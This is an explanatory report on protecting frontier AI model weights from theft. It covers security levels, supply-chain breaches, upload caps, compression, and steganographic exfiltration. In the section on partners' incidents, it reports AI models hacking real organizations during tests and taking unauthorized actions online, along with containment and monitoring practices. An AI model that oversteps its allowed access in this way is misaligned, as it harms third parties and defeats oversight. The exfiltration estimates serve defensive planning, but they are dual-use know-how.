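An amateur with $1,000 has about an even chance of making progress by tricking an employee. An air gap is much harder to defeat, and a routine state operation is no more likely to cross it than a crime syndicate is. But a top-priority state operation will probably cross it, so an air gap alone can't provide SL5.

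A developer cannot use these percentages to determine its own risk of theft. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward the weights, even if several more steps remained. It also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defenses. If the attack was aimed at a particular defense, RAND assumed the company had that defense too. The social engineering scores therefore apply to a weakly protected company, and the air gap scores to one that has at least built an air gap.

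The scores are also for a single attempt. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation had a 2% chance of stealing a developer's weights, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds would be about 18%.

### What the percentages rest on

The scores come from expert judgment rather than measurement. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed the tentative scores to later experts for correction, and then held workshops where experts could debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND described the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some answers were ranges or remarks that it couldn't average. It ignored claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done.

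Showing experts a tentative score probably pulled their answers toward it, so the published numbers may hide some disagreement. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, suppliers, spies and the abilities of states. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most at SL4 and SL5. RAND thought the scores might be too low because so many advanced operations stay secret.

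Progress in AI has probably made some of the scores too low as well. The scale defines attackers by their people, time and money, and AI lets a small team do more with the same resources. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and password cracking. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. It gave OC2 attackers a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting one.

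In 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An individual with $10,000 and a current model may now be closer to OC3 than to OC2, in which case a developer that planned its defenses around the 2024 scores would be underprepared.

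### From SL1 to SL5

RAND defined each security level by the attackers a system can likely stop. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can likely stop OC3 attackers. RAND also gave a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it thought such a system would need. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below. A developer could adopt every measure in a benchmark and still fall short of the level. RAND wrote that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

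SL1 is meant to stop amateur attackers, and most of its protections come with modern devices and cloud services. The company controls and logs access to sensitive files, requires two-factor authentication at login, installs updates fairly often and gives new staff basic security training.

SL2 is meant to defend against professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. A company at this level keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside experts review the defenses, and the company pays people who report flaws. RAND thought the main difficulty was applying ordinary good practice everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, who remain one of the biggest risks.

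SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and it changes how a developer's own staff work. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on dedicated machines. The few people with access reach the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying hard. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer runs a program to identify employees who might steal, and has an elite outside team with access to the design and code try to break in. It also sets decoys for intruders and checks its suppliers.

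SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by capable states. RAND assumed that these attackers would have many zero-days, so the most important protections move from software to hardware. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave the weight storage. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while chips process it, protects the weights in use. The developer also practices stealing its own weights to find weaknesses, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and vets its investors.

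SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Except for copies in production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network. Nobody works near them unsupervised. The developer makes its software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It also has to hide signals that accidentally leak information, such as the time a model takes to answer. RAND was more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels, writing that SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" their attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

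RAND (2024) recommends that developers start with seven measures: centralizing copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access, hardening interfaces, hiring outside teams to attack the defenses, adding redundant layers of security, running insider threat programs and adopting confidential computing. None was widespread in May 2024, but all were feasible within a year.

A year later, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put developers broadly at SL3 in 2026, with a few measures from SL4. For example, Anthropic restricts which programs can run and how fast data can leave, though it enforces the speed limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. Both estimates come from outsiders and predate the security ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic received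 in December 2026.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model that serves customers has to be connected to the internet, and the equipment needed to connect one securely enough for SL5 did not exist.

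RAND suggested devices modeled on hardware security modules, the sealed units that banks and others use to hold secret keys. These modules calculate with a key but never reveal it. A similar device for AI would run the model and release only its answers. RAND excluded measures that needed novel research or might be impossible, so the obstacle was mostly engineering. It expected some changes to take years, since they include rethinking how data centers are built, and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

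RAND has since become more optimistic about running finished models securely. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 facilities used only to run such models, and concluded that proven technology was enough to build one. The design divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Operators have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

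This would suit a government agency or a company that wants to use a finished model, but it doesn't help much with training or research, where the software changes constantly. It is also still only a design. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 work, has called for a national program to reach SL5, which suggests he doesn't expect the market to get there without one.

### From benchmarks to standards

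Security teams need more exact instructions than the 2024 benchmarks provide. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) provides them for SL3 in 262 controls that a developer can put in place step by step over six to twelve months. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, close in number to the 29 that gave OC3 attackers more than a 20% chance of success in 2024.

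RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control in the catalog is a general requirement, often with blanks for an organization to fill in. One control requires two people to authorize certain actions, which the organization specifies.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, adapted the same catalog for the top of the scale. Four controls from its March 2026 draft show how such a requirement becomes concrete (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*):

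- Two people must approve important operations on a protected model or its encryption keys, and at least one must hold the highest internal clearance. The developer can enforce this by splitting a secret between them, so that neither can act alone.
- Machines that can read the weights refuse to run any program that is not on an approved list. Each program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
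- Every entrance to the protected area has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it.

The 2024 benchmarks already included approval by more than one person at SL3, and approved lists and hardware limits at SL4. Government buildings already use two-door entrances. The draft is new mostly in how strictly it applies these controls and how it combines them.

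The protected network in the draft has no outside connections. It contains smaller zones, called weight enclaves, for the machines that need direct access to the weights. AI models may run research experiments in the wider network, but not in the enclaves. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. To move a model to another enclave, people have to carry it there on encrypted drives.

The Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, but does not expect them to switch immediately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft therefore covers only the parts that take longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Developers would need to start on these now to be ready by 2028 or 2029. MATS, a research training program, says the Task Force is building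 mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

That may be too late. The draft is mainly for developers whose models are about to take over AI research. OpenAI expects this to happen by 2028, and the Task Force thinks it will probably happen before SL5 is ready. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether encryption can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgments, this does not imply endorsement.

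NIST (2026) put RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centers, so official guidance may eventually build on them. Outsiders do not yet have an agreed way to check which level a developer meets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists developing one as remaining work, along with deciding when each level should apply and which controls satisfy it.

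### Weak links and independent layers

Having most of the SL4 measures does not by itself place a developer between SL3 and SL4, because a single gap can let an attacker bypass the rest. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a less protected copy of the weights, which a thief can take without facing the other defenses.

Suppose there are *n* separate routes to the weights, and that route *i* works with probability *pᵢ*. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

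1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

With ten routes at 1% each, this is about 10%. If one of the ten is at 50%, it is 54%. The developer could then make the other nine routes ten times safer, at great expense, and the total would drop only to 50%. Fixing the bad route would bring it back to 10%. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Each added layer of defense on a route lowers the chance of theft, because the thief has to get through all of them. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a thief has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% for two layers, 0.8% for four and less than 0.01% for eight.

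Extra layers help much less if their failures aren't independent. If there is also a 2% chance that a single failure opens every layer, perhaps because one administrator controls them all, the total risk is 2.8% with four layers and still 2% with eight. Real layers usually share something, such as a supplier, a team or an operating system. The SL5 draft addresses one such case by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

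The weakest route to the weights therefore sets the level of the whole system. This makes it hard for a developer to be sure of its own level, since it would have to know about every copy of the weights and every route to them. It also explains why the experts could agree on which measures to include but not on which ones contribute most to security. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

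No public evidence settles whether each level would stop the attackers it is meant to stop, because nobody outside the developers and intelligence agencies knows how often capable states have attacked systems at each level, or how often they succeeded. Developers at SL4 are supposed to try to steal their own weights, and it would help if they published the results.

### What the measures cost

According to the 2024 report, cost and effort rise sharply from level to level, though it gives no figure for how much strong security slows research. Much of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary good practice. RAND's estimate of six to twelve months for the SL3 standard suggests a rich company can manage that too, mostly with known methods. From SL4 on, RAND expects significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and the experts disagreed most about the measures that require these sacrifices.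 Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

A good interface can reduce the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, so they don't need full access. But SL5 also restricts how engineers work. They are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to find the fault when a critical system is down. The SL5 draft might also make it impossible to train a single model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange data on physical drives.

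Security measures that affect staff are harder to introduce than those that affect hardware. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, and many of the technical staff are not US citizens. Few leading engineers would move to the desert to work next to a data center. She argues that the United States should welcome anyone who wants to work on its side and can pass a new kind of vetting, which no one has designed yet.

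The SL5 draft would also slow research into models' internal workings, which depends on trying many small ideas quickly. This research would have to take place inside the enclaves, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. In the previous section's worked example, a tenfold cut in the risk of theft was still worthwhile when it halved the speed at which testing removes risk. A developer that went straight to SL5 might well face a slowdown that large, while SL3 would probably cause a much smaller one and would already stop most criminals and insiders.

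Developers can limit the burden by applying the strictest measures to only a few models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the most dangerous models a developer uses internally, such as those without safeguards, and protecting them against at least OC4 attackers. Far fewer people need to use these models than a public product, so isolating them causes less disruption. These measures would also protect models during the months of testing, when fear of theft may tempt a developer to deploy early.

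The SL5 draft allows no outside connections, so a developer would have to take a model out of the protected network to sell access to it, and the weights would then be easier to steal. This would give the developer a reason to keep its best models inside the network longer, though it would earn nothing from customers on them in the meantime.

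## Breaches through suppliers and partners

A developer can secure its own systems and still have its weights stolen through another company's. In the earlier worked example, better security cut the monthly chance of theft from 0.2 to 0.02. Suppose that half of the original 0.2 comes from suppliers, and that the developer cuts its own half tenfold but can't change the suppliers' half. The monthly chance of theft then falls only to 0.11. The developer tests for about 2.3 months instead of 3.9, and the remaining accident risk is 6.4% instead of 2.8%.

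Nobody outside the developers knows what share of their breaches came through suppliers and partners. But attackers have long used suppliers to reach well-defended targets, and two thefts from other industries show how.

### The F-35 designs

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with many other companies. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had repeatedly broken into the program's computers. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* relays the Journal's account that the break-ins began in 2007 or earlier, through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. Fox News' *Official: Classified Information Not Compromised in Cyber Breach of Jet Fighter Program* reported that the spies took several terabytes of data on design and electronics. According to Internet News' *Cyberspies Breach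 U.S. Fighter Data* (2009), they did not reach the most sensitive files, which were on computers with no internet connection.

The Journal relied on unnamed officials, but in June 2013 Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon, publicly confirmed that such thefts were going on. He told a U.S. Senate hearing that he was reasonably confident about the security of the F-35's classified information but "not at all confident" about the unclassified design information, some of which thieves were taking at the time. Asked whether this made the plane easier to attack, Kendall said the main effect was to reduce the time and money that adversaries needed for their own designs, which in this report's terms means the thefts were shortening the American lead.

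The evidence that China was responsible is good, though it comes from intelligence documents rather than a trial. The Washington Free Beacon describes leaked slides in which the National Security Agency (NSA) blames China for taking more than 50 terabytes from American defense and government networks, including secrets of the F-35's radar and engine. If the slides are accurate, either the offline computers did not hold everything important or later intrusions got further. The closest criminal case is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Su Bin, a businessman, admitted helping two people in China break into contractors' networks, including Boeing's, from 2008 to 2014. He advised them on which companies to attack and which files to take. Prosecutors described the two as Chinese military officers. They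 named the C-17 transport plane and "certain fighter jets" as targets, but not the F-35.

A smaller theft in 2016 shows how far down the supply chain the data had spread. *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017), an AFP report, says that an intruder took 30 gigabytes of restricted data on the F-35 and other equipment from an Australian engineering firm with 50 employees. The firm's internet-facing services still used the default passwords "admin" and "guest". According to First 5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data*, the firm was four levels below the main defense contracts and had not updated its software for a year. The intruder got in that July, and Australia's cyber agency learned of the breach in November. The intruder used a tool popular with Chinese hackers, which is weak evidence of who was responsible. Australia's defense industry minister said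 the data was commercial and not classified.

The Pentagon could not run the security of every such firm, but it could decide how much design data each one received, keep the most important files offline, and punish carelessness. It did keep some files offline, apparently with some success, but Kendall was still planning tougher penalties for contractors six years after the first known intrusion.

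In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish used the F-35 as a warning to AI developers. Ladish said that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, and that China built a copycat fighter with the help of stolen plans. The comparison is imperfect because companies that make parts for a plane need some of its design, whereas most of an AI developer's suppliers never need the weights, so the developer can withhold them. But a thief needs only the right hardware to run stolen weights, while building a plane from stolen plans still takes years of engineering.

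### Lapsus$ and Nvidia

Attackers don't need a state's backing to steal through suppliers. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. In its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found no evidence that any state backed the group. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen passwords, tricked employees, and took over people's phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message. They also attacked phone companies and outsourcing firms to reach those firms' clients.

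On February 15, 2022, Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. According to Bloomberg's account of the later trial, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2023), the group took over contractors' accounts and copied a terabyte of data, including firmware, the software built into hardware. It published 80 gigabytes and demanded a ransom for the rest. Nvidia said in a statement that it became aware of the incident on February 23, eight days after the date given at the trial (quoted in HotHardware, *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*).

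Nvidia supplies almost every AI developer, and the theft created risks for its customers. According to Synack's *‘Brazen’ Lapsus$ ransomware group menaces Big Tech*, experts soon found malicious software signed with the digital certificates that Nvidia used for its graphics drivers. A computer that trusts such a signature may accept the software as Nvidia's own.

A London jury convicted a 17-year-old of the Nvidia hack in 2023. Another member, already on bail, broke into the video game company Rockstar from a hotel room in September 2022. He used a mobile phone, the hotel's television and an Amazon Fire TV Stick, according to The Straits Times' *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage gets 7 years’ jail*. Prosecutors said he posed as a worker who had lost a password, then got in with an account linked to a contractor.

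Nvidia could not prevent every attempt to fool a contractor, but it controlled how contractors logged in, which machines they could use and how much each account could access. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists changes that victims of these groups, most of them unnamed, made afterwards. Some switched to physical security keys, checked employees' identities by video before resetting a login, or allowed access only from company-managed machines. Some also required their service providers to use stronger logins and to work through virtual desktops, which keep files on the client's servers.

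The Board found that companies with several layers of defense resisted attacks best. Its evidence is fairly good, since it heard from nearly 40 organizations and individuals. But some known victims declined to take part, and their breaches may have been the most embarrassing.

### What an AI developer's partners can reach

AI developers depend on at least as many suppliers and partners as a chip designer does. The table lists the main ones and what an attacker might get from each.

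| Outside party | What it provides | What a compromise could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Servers that train and run models | Weights, code and customer data |
| Makers of chips and other hardware | Processors, network equipment and their firmware | Anything the machine processes, including weights |
| Data center builders and operators | Buildings, power and cooling | Physical access to machines, and chances for sabotage |
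| Authors of open-source packages | Code that runs inside the developer's own systems | Whatever the machine running it can reach, often code and sometimes weights |
| Data-labeling contractors | Written examples and ratings of a model's answers | Training methods and early model access, plus a chance to plant bad data |
| Identity vendor | Staff logins | Any system that staff can enter |
| Analytics vendor | Statistics on how customers use a product | Customer data |
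| Outside evaluators | Tests of unreleased models | Early model access, and weights if the developer has sent a copy |

The cloud company and the hardware makers matter most for weight theft, because the weights have to pass through their machines. An attacker who controls an identity vendor can log in as an employee who handles the weights, even though the vendor itself may never handle them. Lapsus$ also broke into Okta, a large identity vendor, which shows that these vendors are targets themselves.

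Open-source packages are harder to keep track of. A developer uses many packages that depend on other packages, so it runs code written by people it has never heard of. The Linux kernel alone has more than 20 million lines. An attacker who hides a few malicious lines in a popular package needs no contact with the developer, because the developer's machines will download and run them. The SolarWinds attackers spread malicious code in much the same way, through a routine software update.

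A breach that exposes only records about people can still help a thief. Ladish gives the example of Chinese hackers who took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including answers from security clearance applications. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, so the hackers could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because their names were missing from the stolen files. A list of an AI developer's customers or contractors is much less sensitive, but it would help an attacker choose whom to trick or bribe.

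Weights can also leak through customers who receive them. A customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, and stronger security at Mistral would not have stopped that person from uploading the file.

### Incidents at AI developers' partners

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics vendor, had copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who build software on its models. OpenAI said the breach did not expose chats, passwords, payment details or the keys customers use to access its models. The loss was minor compared with the theft of model weights. OpenAI removed the cause by dropping Mixpanel, but it could not do without a chip maker in the same way.

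The most instructive case so far involved outside evaluators rather than a break-in by an attacker. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported the three incidents in which its Claude models had hacked real organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the tests ran in a third party's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, although the test instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards against hacking, as it does for such tests, so that the evaluator could measure what the model could do.

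No weights or secrets leaked, so the incidents are weak evidence about theft, but they show how a developer can overlook its partners while working hard on its own security. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, but admits that it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." It largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, which the partner was responsible for in these cases. It generally reviewed only a sample of the records, and only after the tests ended.

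Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then asked every organization that tests them with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices:

- The model runs in an isolated environment. By default it can connect only to the model's own interface, and the access keys stay outside the environment.
- Before testing starts, the evaluator checks the isolation and has the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
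- The evaluator confirms that each task is solvable, since a model faced with an impossible one tends to look for other ways to finish it.
- The instructions say which systems the model may touch, and they give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setup that may turn out to be wrong.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model goes out of bounds.

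These rules seem sensible, and the one about access keys would also help against thieves. An evaluator that reaches the model only through an interface has no weights to steal. But Anthropic describes the practices as commitments by its partners and doesn't say how it will check them. Even without the weights, a spy at an evaluator could learn what an unreleased model can do, or use it for hacking with its safeguards already reduced, and the rules do nothing to prevent this.

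Evaluators sometimes give models internet access on purpose because some tests require it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that a Claude model it had deliberately connected took unauthorized actions online during a test. Anthropic says it will decide with evaluators whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that acts without authorization.

Developers can also endanger their partners. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face. An attacker who did the same could have tried to alter the models and data that other developers download from the site.

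### Gladstone's claims about data centers

The broadest public warning about AI's physical supply chain came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, an American consulting firm that works on AI and national security. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, summarizes what the firm reported:

- Attackers could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000.
- Chinese-made parts offer ways to spy on data centers or sabotage them, and China dominates the supply of hardware so thoroughly that developers have no alternative.
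- Chinese intelligence can probably already get at important secrets of American developers, including weights and architectures.
- Hackers can work out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware that runs it.

Arnold, a political scientist who favors much stricter security, thinks Gladstone had unusual inside access, probably because of its ties to the federal government. That access makes Gladstone's report worth taking seriously but also hard to check, though outsiders can check some of its claims much better than others.

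The claim about power consumption is the easiest to test, because researchers can repeat such an experiment on their own hardware. It is also less alarming than it first appears, since a small model's architecture amounts to a few facts, while extracting a frontier model's weights from a power signal would require recovering vastly more information.

Outsiders can also find at least a rough figure for China's share of the market for a given part. A large share shows that China has an opportunity to tamper with the part, but not that anyone has done so. To show that, an inspector would have to find a hidden function in a real component.

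Readers can't judge the $20,000 figure without knowing the method and the site, and publishing those would help attackers. If the figure is right, the attack costs more than the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional, but a crime syndicate could easily afford it. The attack would be sabotage, so it would threaten a developer's lead more than the secrecy of its weights.

The claim that Chinese intelligence can probably already reach the weights is the most serious and the hardest to verify. No public evidence confirms that it has stolen them, but as the first section explained, a theft by an intelligence service would probably stay secret. Gladstone's view deserves some credence as the judgment of people who talked to insiders, but it shouldn't count as a documented breach.

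### Contracts, audits and doing without

The cheapest remedy is to write security into contracts. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends requiring service providers to meet standards similar to the client's own. This gives a developer grounds to drop a careless supplier, and it probably works best on companies that depend on the developer's business. A young developer can't dictate terms to Nvidia, for example. Contracts also work badly further down the supply chain. A firm four levels down has no contract with the company at the top, so each company in between has to pass the terms on and enforce them. And a firm with 50 employees could never pay a penalty large enough to cover the loss of a fighter jet's design or a frontier model.

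Audits show whether a supplier follows the security rules in its contract. Almost any inspection of the Australian firm would have found the default passwords, provided that someone knew the firm held F-35 data. But an audit covers a supplier's security only on the day of the visit, and a single changed setting can expose a system the next day. Anthropic's rule that evaluators verify their isolation before every evaluation is therefore more useful than a yearly certificate would be.

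Having fewer suppliers helps more reliably, because nobody can break in through a vendor that has no access. A developer loses little by dropping an analytics service but a great deal by dropping outside evaluators, who test models for dangers it may have missed. Many evaluators already complain of having too little time. When Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests, it made its partners safer to work with later but had less outside testing in the meantime. A developer that permanently cut off evaluators for security reasons would lose some of the testing that security is supposed to allow time for. It can usually avoid this by giving evaluators access to the model through an interface and keeping the weights.

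Some companies replace outside products with their own. The largest technology companies run custom firmware on many of their machines and maintain their own fixes for open-source software, though they still have to trust the processors they buy from Intel and AMD. This work takes large teams of specialists. A small developer that wrote its own login system to avoid relying on Okta would probably end up with a worse one.

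A developer can also build its own data centers. This lets it control who enters the building and design the site to protect the weights, as RAND's SL5 plans require. But the chips and electrical equipment still come from the same factories, so the problem with Chinese-made parts remains. Arnold notes that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, and frontier models improve much faster.

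### A large cloud or one's own servers

For a young company, renting from a large cloud provider is probably safer than running its own servers. In 2022, Anthropic's security team had two part-time members, according to Ladish, who was one of them. By early 2024 it had a few dozen. A large provider has many more specialists, who look for flaws in its hardware and software full-time and often hear about new ones before the public does. It also has years of experience defending other customers against attacks.

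Large cloud providers can be breached too. Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds. A big provider is an attractive target because a single break-in might reach many customers. Its administrators could also be bribed or threatened into misusing their access, unless confidential computing keeps them away from customers' data. And the provider can't protect a customer that gives too many of its own employees access to the weights.

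The security advantage of using a large cloud provider shrinks as a developer adds more providers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10% chance per year of stealing the weights from a young developer's own servers and a 3% chance of stealing them from a large cloud. If the developer puts copies on several clouds and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 6% with two clouds, 9% with three and 11% with four. So a developer that rents from whichever providers have spare chips can lose the benefit of each one's good security. It would do better to keep unreleased models with the provider it trusts most and send only released models to the others.

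The balance may also change as a developer grows and draws the attention of states. By then it can afford its own security team, and it may want buildings, networks and staff checks that a provider with thousands of other customers won't offer. The large cloud probably remains the better choice against criminal gangs for longer, since it already has the ordinary defenses that stop most of them, and the developer would have to build those from scratch in a new data center.

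## How fast stolen weights can leave a data center

A thief who takes over a server that runs a model still has to get the weights out of the building. An accomplice can carry them out on a drive, or the thief can send them over the network, which takes far longer than sending a stolen password file because the weights are so large. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. Sending them takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a decent home connection, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

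A developer can protect the weights by capping how much data leaves the data center, even if it doesn't know how the thief got in. A lower cap means the thief has to stay hidden for longer. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) made a detailed early case for this approach. (Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems.) Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits and expected to lower them over time until theft became very difficult even for an intruder deep inside its systems.

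The cap on outbound data has to cover the whole site, because a thief can split the weights among many servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). For a 2-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server, which takes under half an hour to send even if each server is limited to 1 megabit per second.

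### How small a thief can make the weights

All these times assume that the thief sends the weights as they are. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far a thief could compress them first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their size. They can't compress them much further because their servers calculate with the compressed weights for every token, so unpacking has to take almost no computation and the model has to work well immediately. A thief only has to unpack the weights once, and can then repair the damage from compression with further training.

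Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compressed each model, decompressed it, trained it a little more, and tested it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
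| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when Brown and colleagues made it 14 times smaller. The training to repair it used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data Alibaba used to train the model. To check that the repair wasn't teaching the model from scratch, they gave the same training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6, about what guessing would get on a four-choice test.

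The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It also got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so it's unclear whether compression harms larger models more or this one just needed more training. At 5-fold compression, the method did no better than an existing technique meant for ordinary use.

Brown and colleagues claim that weights can be compressed up to 100-fold, which depends on their view that larger models are easier to compress. As evidence, they compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, 160 times smaller, and the decompressed weights differed very little from the originals. But they didn't run the full tests on that model, and it could work badly even with small errors in its weights. The well-supported figure is about 14-fold, for one small model on one multiple-choice test. It is unknown whether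 a frontier model compressed that much could still do long hacking or research tasks. A thief with a large budget could also repair the model with far more than a billion tokens of training.

In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), Brown and Mazeika had already reported up to 16-fold compression. The next table repeats the opening arithmetic for a model with a trillion weights.

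| Bits per weight | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 4 (ordinary compression) | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1.15 (worked on the smaller model) | 144 gigabytes | 3.2 hours | 13 days |
| 0.1 (not tested on any task) | 12.5 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A cap that seems to delay theft of the weights by half a year may therefore delay it by only two weeks. Two weeks is still useful if the security team would notice the theft within days, but a developer that set its cap using the uncompressed size of the weights would overestimate the delay more than tenfold.

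### A model of the whole theft

Brown and colleagues also estimated how likely such a theft is to succeed. In their scenario, the thief can already read the weights on a server that answers customers but can't enter the building. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so everything that leaves has to look like an ordinary answer. The thief opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. Hiding data inside innocent-looking data is called steganography.

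The number of days this takes is

*T* = *Mc*/(*ENs*).

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each account per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

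The estimate for a model the size of GPT-4 assumes 1.8 trillion weights, 32-fold compression, 200,000 fake accounts out of 100 million daily users, a 10% share for hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The formula gives these results, depending on how much an average customer receives each day.

| Daily output per customer | Uncompressed: time | Chance of success | 32-fold: time | Chance of success |
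|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and 1 image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | Over 99% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99% | 4.4 hours | Over 99% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99% | 7 minutes | Over 99% |

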